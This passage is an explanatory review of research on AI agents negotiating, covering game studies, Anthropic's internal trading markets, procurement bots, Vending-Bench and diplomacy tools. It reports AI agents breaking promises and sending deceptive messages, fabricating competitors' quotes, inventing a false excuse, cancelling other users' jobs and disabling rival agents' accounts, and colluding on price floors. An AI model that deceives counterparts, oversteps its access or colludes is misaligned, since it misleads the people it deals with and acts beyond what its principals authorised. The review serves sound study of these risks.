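*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested this more systematically. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score added years survived, supply centres held at the end, and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The weakest model, a small one from Google, scored 29.4. Surviving to the end is worth 25 points, so o3 earned 16.2 points from conquest and early wins, nearly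 four times the weakest model's 4.4. Scores correlated at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

For four of the models, the researchers also tracked promises over eight games each. One AI judge picked out France's promises, and another checked France's next orders against them.

| Share of promises broken | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi K2 |
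|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. Kimi K2 promised to join attacks more often, but this explains little of the gap, because it would still have broken about 48% with the same mix of promises as Gemini.

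Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders are especially hard to write correctly. The judges counted any failure to act as a broken promise, and in a check on 50 messages they agreed with each other only moderately. Broken promises to stay neutral are better evidence of intent, because a player can keep such a promise by doing nothing.

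The most and least reliable of the four models finished second and third, with scores too close to separate, so the results also don't fit the idea that the best players lie the most. Four models are too few to show whether more capable models become more or less trustworthy.

Talking may even have hurt o3's performance. When Duffy and colleagues banned communication, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With communication, it led by only 0.65, which could be due to chance. Other players stayed friendly to o3 even as its army grew, and the researchers suggest that this made o3 reluctant to take territory from its friends. That reluctance is a disadvantage in a game only one player can win, though it might help in a real alliance.

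As in two-party bargaining, instructions made a large difference. When prompted to attack constantly, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three out of ten.

### People and AI in an alliance game

Duffy and colleagues' games had no human players. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put people and newer models in the same game, a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to capture two particular regions. On each turn, a player can negotiate privately with one opponent and send troops to help an opponent. Agreements are not binding.

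Forty Berkeley students and staff played a total of 82 games, each against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with an AI in place of the person.

| Player in the seat | Games won | Agreements kept | Promises of troops per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | 0.06 |
| Mixed group of six AI models | 22.0% | 70.2% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 0.52 |

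People did much better than the average agent, but no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. They mostly made simple deals in which they gave up nothing. Gemini was much more generous with its troops but won just as often, so it must have compensated in some other way, perhaps with better tactics. The difference in reliability between people and AI agents was statistically significant only for Gemini, although the abstract calls people "significantly less reliable partners" than AI agents.

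A negotiator can also keep its agreements and still be dishonest. Gemini's private reasoning showed that it had sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations. The study had no such record of people's thoughts, so it could not compare their rate of deception with Gemini's.

Negotiation mattered in this game. Over a larger set of 162 starting positions, the mixed group of agents won 22.2% of games normally and 12.3% when they could not negotiate. Telling an agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7%, and telling it to bargain harder, with no mention of deception, raised it to 30.9%, a difference of only about three games. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on encouraging agents to lie. These extra wins came against other AI agents, most of which readily accepted first offers.

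### When models make promises to a group

Simpler games make it easier to see why models break promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of cases. But the researchers wrote the announcements, and a model may not treat a promise as binding if it did not choose to make it.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed this problem. It had five agents play ten rounds of six games, including the restaurant bill. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, heard the others' announcements and then acted.

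The same model could keep most or all of its promises in one game and break most of them in another. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depends on whichever member makes the least effort, but broke 61.9% of them in one where somebody has to volunteer to make a sacrifice for the group. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in the least-effort game and 96.7% in the restaurant-bill game. In the games where promises were broken most often, agents had usually planned to break them before they spoke. Lying rates measured in one kind of negotiation, such as the 11 to 40 lies per 100 messages in *PieArena*, are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in another.

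Broken promises did not always hurt the group. In the restaurant game, five copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points each, close to the most that all five could get at once. Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many promises, but they announced the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one, and got 2 points each.

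In groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agents soon became honest about their orders. In the first round, about nine in ten announced the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, all of them ordered the expensive meal and said beforehand that they would. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their scores stayed at 2 points.

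Llama did badly when the other agents ran on a different model. One Llama agent among four copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.82 points while the others averaged 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The gap did not close over ten rounds. These scores would result if the majority always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half of them with Claude. Llama seems to have relied on the others' announcements, and speaking last, after hearing all of them, made its results worse.

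### Honesty, loyalty and intelligence

An older experiment gives more reason to hope that machines can keep their word. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall and colleagues (2018) built an algorithm called S# that learned to play repeated two-player games and could send its partner short messages. It cooperated with people and with other algorithms about as well as people cooperate with each other. According to BYU News, the news site of Jacob Crandall's university, machines running S# were better than people in most cases at finding compromises that helped both sides.

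Crandall attributed much of S#'s success to honesty. The researchers had programmed S# not to lie, while about half of the people lied at some point. Crandall said that two people who were honest and loyal "would have done as well as two machines". People also tended to abandon partnerships that were working, Crandall told the science news site Inverse, whereas S# learned to maintain cooperation once it began.

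Testing this explanation directly would require rerunning the games with people who could not break their promises, and with a version of S# that could break its own. If the pairs of people bound by their promises then did as well as the machines, honesty and loyalty would explain the original gap. If they still did worse, the algorithm must also have been better at finding good compromises.

The restaurant games help separate these qualities. GPT-5.2 and Claude became honest but gained nothing from it, because they announced that they would not cooperate and then didn't. The Llama agents' actions did not match their announcements, but they got nearly the best result because they kept ordering the cheap meal. Sticking to a cooperative choice mattered more than telling the truth about it. But Llama's losses among other models show that a loyal agent also needs to judge whom to be loyal to.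 If more intelligence led directly to more cooperation, GPT-5.2 and Claude should have settled on the cheap meal, since they had ten rounds to propose it.

Loyalty also helps only in some games. Crandall's games let both players gain from a lasting partnership. In *Cooperate to Compete*, where only one player can win, O'Neill and colleagues told some agents to deal with a single partner. These agents kept 77.0% of their agreements, compared with 70.6% without this instruction, but won 16.7% of games instead of 22.2%. The drop in wins might be due to chance, but the agents gained no obvious advantage from being more reliable.

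### Sharing a lake, a budget and a calendar

In other tests, agents share a resource they could use up. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, too little to repeat the catch the next month.

A simulation called GovSim, described in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), gave groups of AI agents three problems of this kind. Only the most powerful models of the time ever shared sustainably, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. They needed to communicate to succeed. All five agents in these runs used the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). It helped to remind each agent what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. This suggests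 that the agents lacked foresight as well as goodwill, and newer models should be better at foreseeing consequences.

Newer models still have trouble sharing when they work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had their own agent. They used four settings:

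- researchers sharing an overnight computing budget
- programmers waiting to merge their code before a deadline
- patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic
- groups ordering food or booking a trip together

The users wanted different things, but sensible compromises were possible in each setting. The scores below show how close each arrangement came to the best possible result for the group. For the clinic, they instead show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

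| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group bookings, one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. In one version of the computing task, four users had jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text, but shared a budget of 100 million, so the team had to decide which jobs to drop. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, roughly four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference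 usually scored higher. Opus 5 never interfered in this way, and it spread the results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 or the OpenAI models did.

Timing caused much of the trouble in the group bookings. The agent that placed the order nearly always had a message about the special request waiting for it, but had received that message before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the researchers reran the failed bookings with a rule that agents had to read their messages before paying, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% in reruns without the rule. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%), perhaps because all the agents could read the same patient notes.

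Simple instructions fixed much of this. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on what relatives told them and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's score rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. This was higher than the coordinator's score, but the coordinator had not received the same instructions. In the computing task, adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value helped teams of every size, and teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator.

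These fixes suggest that the teams mostly lacked a shared rule for whose needs came first. A coordinator can set priorities without bargaining because it knows what every user wants and can decide alone. It resembles the AI mediator in Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiment, except that nobody can refuse its decision. A researcher whose jobs come last might reasonably prefer a separate agent that argues for them, even if the group does worse. The study also did not include teams of people, who might have done better or worse.

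Agents can even get in each other's way because they think too much alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services or waited. The services could complete eight requests, but groups using any of five models left some of this capacity unused, even after seeing evidence that it had grown. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste. Agents that reason identically can use these numbers to make different choices, for example if those with low numbers choose one service and those with high numbers choose the other, whereas a group of people would vary somewhat without any help. When all nine agents received the same number, two of the models still chose each service about as often overall as they did with different numbers, but the results were markedly worse.

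### What fixed rules and scores leave out

How much a player gains by keeping a promise in these games depends on the scoring. A Diplomacy player who wants to win outright eventually has to betray their last ally, so a model that breaks promises may just be playing well. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses a variant called Welfare Diplomacy, which has no single winner. Each year, players earn one point for every supply centre they hold beyond the number of their military units. A country with six centres and six units earns nothing, but it would earn four points a year if it could safely disband four units. Its neighbours could do the same, so a disarmament deal that would be foolish in the original game becomes worth making and keeping. Promise-keeping rates from ordinary Diplomacy would probably be a poor guide to how the same models behave in this variant.

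Researchers can avoid depending on a single game by testing agents in many. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest built for this purpose. Entrants submitted agents for situations in which the parties' interests partly conflict, and the contest tested how well the agents' abilities carried over to new situations. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the scenarios were short, which leaves little time for an alliance to form and break.

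Even a large collection of games gives every player a score and a list of legal moves, but real parties can change both. The five friends at the restaurant could ask for separate bills, which would end the problem without anyone having to be honest. States fishing the same waters can set up an inspectorate, trade fishing rights for something else, or bring in another country. Much of a diplomat's skill lies in devising such arrangements and getting others to accept them, but players of Diplomacy cannot propose new rules. A government that breaks a treaty will also need its neighbours to sign the next one, whereas players can leave a betrayal behind when the game ends.

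## Trades that AI agents have made for real people and firms

In games and tournaments, researchers tell agents what their principals want. An agent selling a real person's bicycle has to find out what the bicycle is worth to its owner, who loses money if the deal is bad. A few companies have now let agents make trades like this. Most accounts of the results come from companies that build or use the agents, so it matters a lot how each company measured success.

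### Sixty-nine colleagues and their agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among the company's San Francisco employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agents should behave. Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents advertised and haggled in the office chat system, and could not consult the volunteers once trading began. More than 500 items were on offer, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The volunteers met afterwards to hand over the goods.

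The agents bargained in ordinary language. One volunteer wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. That agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful buyer would keep private. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and belongings, and told nobody until the end which one was real. In the real market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the comparison is fairer than one between people who chose to pay for different agents.

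### What the weaker agent cost

Opus did better on almost everything Anthropic could count. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Result | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
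| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so these price differences are large. The real market had 2.7 deals per volunteer. Someone who bought that many items and sold that many through Haiku would have ended up about $14 worse off than with Opus, and would also have missed some deals.

Part of the advantage came from Opus's opening prices. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Opus sold a folding bike for $65, but when Haiku was the seller, the same buyer paid $38 for it. Anthropic warns that its price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

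Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap overstates the extra cost of using Haiku as a buyer, because the two groups bought different items. For the same item, the difference was $2.45, as shown in the table.

These results fit the finding of Zhu, Sun and colleagues that weaker agents get their users worse prices. They also show that people might gain little if everyone upgraded. Switching the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and switching the buyer lowers it by $2.45, so if both switch, the price rises by only 23 cents. Each person has a reason to pay for the better agent, but most of the benefit comes at the expense of people who don't. Opus users' extra deals could benefit the whole market, though some may be deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

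Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, worry about this on a larger scale. They expect a vast, unplanned economy of AI agents to emerge, closely connected to the human one, and warn that it could make inequality worse. One remedy they consider is allocating resources through auctions designed to be fair. Project Deal adds some evidence that an agent's quality can matter, but it does not show that wealthier people would end up with better agents, which depends on what good agents cost.

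### Would anyone notice?

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

The rankings are weak evidence of whether people could tell the agents apart. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant. The actual split of 17 to 11 could occur if nobody could tell the agents apart, but also if most people could. Volunteers also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, so someone might reasonably have preferred a bundle with a worse price because it included an item they liked more.

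Real customers would find it even harder to notice that their agent had got them a worse price. The survey showed volunteers the results of all four markets, but someone whose agent sells their bike for $38 does not normally learn that another agent would have got $65.

Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. One volunteer wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item than other sellers, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

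In the tournaments, by contrast, instructions sometimes mattered a lot. This is probably partly because asking an agent to be tough gives it little strategy to follow, whereas the Yale tournament's prompt included expert advice. The volunteers also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for toughness may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people prompted their agents did affect how the agents performed.

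### A good price for the wrong snowboard

One volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which shows that an agent can bargain well and still fail the person it represents.

Suppose the agent believes that a snowboard is worth $100 to the person it is buying for. The seller asks $90 but would accept $50, and the agent gets the price down to $55. By the agent's figures, the deal creates $50 of joint surplus, and the buyer gets $45 of it, or 90%. But the buyer already has the same board, and a spare is worth only $20 to him. He has lost $35 and the seller has gained $5, so the trade has destroyed $30 of value. Negotiating the lowest price the seller would accept would have saved the buyer only another $5, whereas he would have avoided the whole $35 loss if the agent had asked whether he already had a snowboard and then not bought one.

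Anthropic studied this problem more carefully in Project Swap, the book-trading sequel of September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. After short chats about their reading, their agents pitched the books to each other and haggled on an open trading floor. The goal was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent had judged their taste.

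Ten books make 45 pairs, so at 61% accuracy the agents put about 27 in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and perhaps it is, but about 18 pairs were still in the wrong order. Such a mistake hardly matters if the owner would enjoy both books equally, but ranking a book they would never finish above a favourite can ruin the trade.

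Anthropic blames most of the market's shortfall on this missing knowledge rather than on poor trading. The owners' own rankings can be used to separate the two causes. In an invented example, the best possible distribution of books scores 100 points by those rankings. Agents that traded perfectly on what they believed would reach 70, but the agents actually reach 66. Missing knowledge then accounts for 30 of the lost points and poor trading for 4. A market with this pattern would gain far more from better interviews than from better trading.

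Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This evidence is firmer than Project Deal's because the experimenters varied the instructions deliberately, whereas in Project Deal the instructions depended on what each owner asked for. But even a very good model cannot know that its owner has already read the thriller on offer if the owner never said so.

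An agent could ask its user about details that an instruction leaves out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to buy new shoes that doesn't specify the size, the budget or the date by which the person needs them. Any sensible human assistant would know that these matter, but an agent that takes the order literally may not. An agent that asks about everything takes up some of the time it was supposed to save. The rules of Project Deal prevented agents from consulting anyone, an arrangement that Anthropic says it would not recommend in practice.

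Owners also care about how their agents behave. One volunteer in Project Deal wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so an agent that won him an extra $3 by being pushy would have served him badly. Another agent, while arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for its slow reply and falsely claimed that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a person on the internet. The outing went ahead and did no harm, but the owner had never asked the agent to make an excuse.

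Sometimes several principals want incompatible things. In one test in *Patterns and problems*, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept killing each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. This was the right result because none of them had the authority to choose the language. More capable models were not better in every way, however, since some of the Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace.

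### Agents that buy for large companies

Firms were using automated negotiators before today's language models existed. Fortune (2021) reported that by April 2021, Walmart and the electrical distributor Wesco were using Pactum's chatbot to negotiate contracts, and the shipping company Maersk was trying it out. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting contracts are binding.

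These systems have much less freedom than the agents in Project Deal. Pactum's *Capture savings* explains that a client decides once what to ask for, such as longer payment terms or a discount, and sets the limits. The agents then negotiate with every supplier on the list by themselves. At Maersk, by contrast, a human expert approves each final agreement, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre (CTL). The same source describes the systems that Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used for maintenance and operations contracts as semi-autonomous.

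The contracts are mostly small. A teaching case from the business school Thunderbird says that there are many of them and that handling them by hand takes time away from strategic deals. An agent can be useful here even if it bargains worse than a person. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 a year with a small supplier. A human buyer could win a 3% discount, worth $300, but this would take a day of the buyer's time, which costs $400, so the firm leaves the contract alone. An agent that wins only 1.5% saves $150 at almost no cost. This is the transaction-cost argument, and it means that a firm's savings can grow a great deal without any improvement in bargaining skill.

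| Firm | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart and Maersk pilots | Cost savings and higher supplier engagement, no amounts | Thunderbird |
| Maersk | Better prices after more rounds with the same supplier | MIT CTL |
| Vodafone | "Significant savings", no amount | MIT CTL |
| Honeywell | 80% supplier engagement | Pactum |
| Unnamed Fortune 50 retailer | Average early-payment discount of 1.5% | Pactum |

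The two universities have no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the software works, but their descriptions are the vaguest. The exact figures come from Pactum, the company selling it. Pactum says more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its system, though most of that money would have gone to suppliers anyway.

Pactum's 80% engagement figure for Honeywell also doesn't show how many suppliers signed agreements. If 80 out of 100 suppliers join the talks and half of those sign, the closing rate is 40%. Even with a count of signed agreements, readers would need to know how many suppliers signed on terms the firm would have got without asking.

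The Pactum case study *A Fortune 50 retailer achieves 1.5% savings through early payment discounts* reports the retailer's saving, but whether the discount created any value depends on what the suppliers would otherwise have paid to borrow. If a retailer normally pays a $100,000 invoice after 60 days, a supplier that accepts 1.5% less for payment after 30 days gives up $1,500 to have the money a month sooner. If the supplier would otherwise have borrowed that money at 24% a year, the loan would have cost about $1,940, so it comes out about $440 ahead. If it could have borrowed at 8%, the loan would have cost about $650, so it loses about $850, though the retailer's accounts show the same saving.

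Pactum also says that 82% of suppliers preferred negotiating with its system to negotiating with a person, and that 90% called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had. Suppliers may like the system because they can answer at any hour and it stays polite. They may also like it because it concedes more than a person would, which would be worse for Pactum's clients.

Maersk's improving prices suggest that the system was learning about each supplier, though prices across the whole market might have been falling at the time. To tell the difference, Maersk would need to know what prices its human buyers got from similar suppliers over the same months.

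Supplier relationships are the most common worry. Thunderbird's case mentions difficulty in maintaining them and in balancing automation with personal contact. PYMNTS recounts a more alarming hypothetical that Rohan Sharma described for the World Economic Forum, in which an agent renegotiates contracts at scale for small gains, exactly as the firm asked, and drives a critical supplier out of business. Small discounts could plausibly do this. If a supplier has a profit margin of 4% and its customers' agents win 1.5% off its prices every year, it would be selling at a loss after three years, assuming its costs stayed the same. Each round would look like a saving to the customers, and an agent rewarded only for discounts would have no incentive to stop.

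### Vending machines, invented quotes and broken truces

Vending-Bench 2, a test from the San Francisco company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent $500 to run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Suppliers may try to exploit the agent, and according to Futurism, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled mostly because it trusted them too much. In one case it paid a supplier before it had the specification for its order.

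Better models got good prices, in Andon's words, "whether through persistent negotiation or by finding better suppliers", as quoted in Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. Finding a better supplier is a different skill from negotiating. A model that finds a supplier selling drinks at $1.20 does not need to argue with one who charges $1.50. Its outside option has improved, so it can do well even if it is a fairly timid negotiator.

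Some models invented alternative offers to use in negotiations. Andon found that Claude Opus 5, for example, made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A simulated supplier may simply lower its price in response, but a real one might ask to see the quote or happen to know the competitor.

In the Arena version of the test, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they used human pseudonyms. In the round of 24 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

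All three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The agreement would have benefited all three sellers, but Sol could earn more by undercutting the other two while they kept to it. Suppose there are 90 customers, who all go to the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If Sol charges $2.14 instead, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60.

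Opus 5 was less reliable overall. TechRepublic reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model (Sol) and one for Kimi. These counts would be more useful alongside the number of truces each model made, since a model that makes more has more chances to break them. Opus 5 also recognised at one point that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Sol broke fewer truces than Opus 5 and paid its customers more in refunds ($655 over six runs, compared with $8.54), but still finished ahead, so these results don't support the idea that breaking more promises helps a model win.

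A price floor can be a good agreement for the sellers who negotiate it, but the customers who pay for it aren't in the talks. If competition would have brought the price down to $1.70, a $2.15 floor that held would cost every customer an extra 45 cents. In *Patterns and problems*, Anthropic found that agents can reach such agreements very easily. It put three to eight agents in a pricing game as sellers with identical costs. Those with a private channel agreed on price floors by the third round, and those who couldn't communicate directly still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Firms that want their agents to be good at finding deals with rivals will have to make sure the agents know which deals are illegal.

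The instructions probably encouraged the agents to be ruthless. An Arena prompt threatened to shut down agents that did not make enough money, according to *Andon Labs*, an entry in an independent index to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. Futurism reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a steep markup. This is closer to hard bargaining than to cheating, since the competitors may still have benefited from having something to sell in an otherwise empty vending machine.

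A model's final bank balance is a weak measure of how well it bargains. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists inventory, orders, pricing, daily fees and disruptions among the things a model has to manage besides negotiating with suppliers. A model that buys drinks for $1.20 but keeps running out could end the year with the same balance as one that pays $1.50 and is always in stock. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs when it had the location to itself, the highest score on the leaderboard at the time, but it came second when it had rivals.

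Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, focuses less on bargaining than its earlier ones. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own businesses and run them in the real world. The 15 businesses shown had made 12 sales in total, so they had few customers to negotiate with. All were losing money, with losses from $18 to $503.

In the clearest example of hostile human counterparts, journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked the AI running their office shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock (PYMNTS, *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026). According to Blockworks, Anthropic suggested that the agent's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, may have filled up. That would explain why the agent lost track of its task, but whatever the cause, it is a serious weakness in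 a shopkeeper if customers can talk it into giving away goods.

Newer models seem harder to fool in at least one respect. In another test in *Patterns and problems*, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could catch the liar by noticing which scout contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent facing a persuasive customer has a harder job, because it may have no honest source to check the customer's story against.

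### Comparing agents with human buyers

A large firm could easily answer some of the remaining questions. It could randomly divide its small suppliers into three groups and have an agent negotiate with one, human buyers negotiate with another, and nobody negotiate with the third. The third group would show how much of the saving comes from negotiating at all. If discounts typically vary by about 5 percentage points from one supplier to the next, 400 suppliers in each group would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1 point between two groups' average discounts. Firms with thousands of suppliers have enough. The firm would also have to count failed talks, and check a year later which suppliers had raised their prices, delivered late or left.

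Project Deal's random assignment compared only two versions of Claude. There was no comparison group of Anthropic employees selling the same belongings to each other in person, so the 186 deals might be more or fewer than employees would have made without agents. Colleagues might have immediately agreed on a price halfway between their offers, or given some items away.

The sums were also small. A $27 loss on a broken bike is minor, but an agent that badly handles a house sale or a lawsuit settlement could cost its principal years of income. Companies mostly keep their most important contracts for people, which is prudent but means that evidence about agents in those negotiations will arrive slowly. Agents that succeed with routine contracts may not succeed with important ones, because a routine supplier usually has a known product and a few terms to discuss, while a strategic partner may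 want something that nobody has thought to include in the terms.

Suppliers may also get better at dealing with agents. Most have dealt with an automated buyer only a few times, and many are keen to keep a customer the size of Walmart. If a supplier learns that an agent always improves its offer twice before stopping, it will refuse the first two offers, and so will every other supplier that hears about it. Human buyers have habits too, but a firm that uses one agent for all its contracts exposes the same habits to thousands of suppliers at once.

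## AI in diplomacy between states

Foreign ministries, like companies, keep their most important negotiations for people, but diplomats have begun to use AI to prepare for talks. Peacebuilders have used it to draft joint statements for several sides to consider, and researchers have tested AI mediators on volunteers. In principle, AI could also negotiate by itself with the authority to bind a government. That is still only a proposal, and the nearest evidence comes from simulated crises.

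### Preparing a negotiator

Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of Russia's president, said at a Moscow conference in November 2026 that AI helps people prepare for negotiations. According to АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), he described asking an AI what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then how to make it better reflect Russia's position and concerns. A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), says he was referring to a peace agreement with Ukraine, but the remarks АПН quotes mention no particular talks.

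Dmitriev's second question would make a draft better for Russia, but no easier for the other side to accept. A negotiator also needs to know which changes would make the other government walk away. Secrecy is another problem, because diplomats who type the worst terms their government would accept into a foreign company's chatbot may be giving them away. АПН finds it unclear whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, because he had earlier described discussing Russia with Grok, an American chatbot.

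In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate body's campus in Bonn and used AI to organise their priorities and find common ground among themselves, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). Small delegations could gain a lot from using AI this way, since they have few people to read long drafts and compare positions. The US State Department has set up a hub that encourages its staff to experiment with AI.

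More ambitious tools are at an earlier stage. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* describes the launch of MOVE 37, a project at Harvard's Belfer Center to build prototype AI tools for diplomacy. Another project, Strategic Headwinds, has built a simulator of peace terms for Russia and Ukraine. It draws on 374 past peace agreements and on experts' views about which trade-offs each side might accept, according to IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*. It is hard to tell whether preparing with these tools leads to better agreements, because a ministry cannot repeat the same talks without AI.

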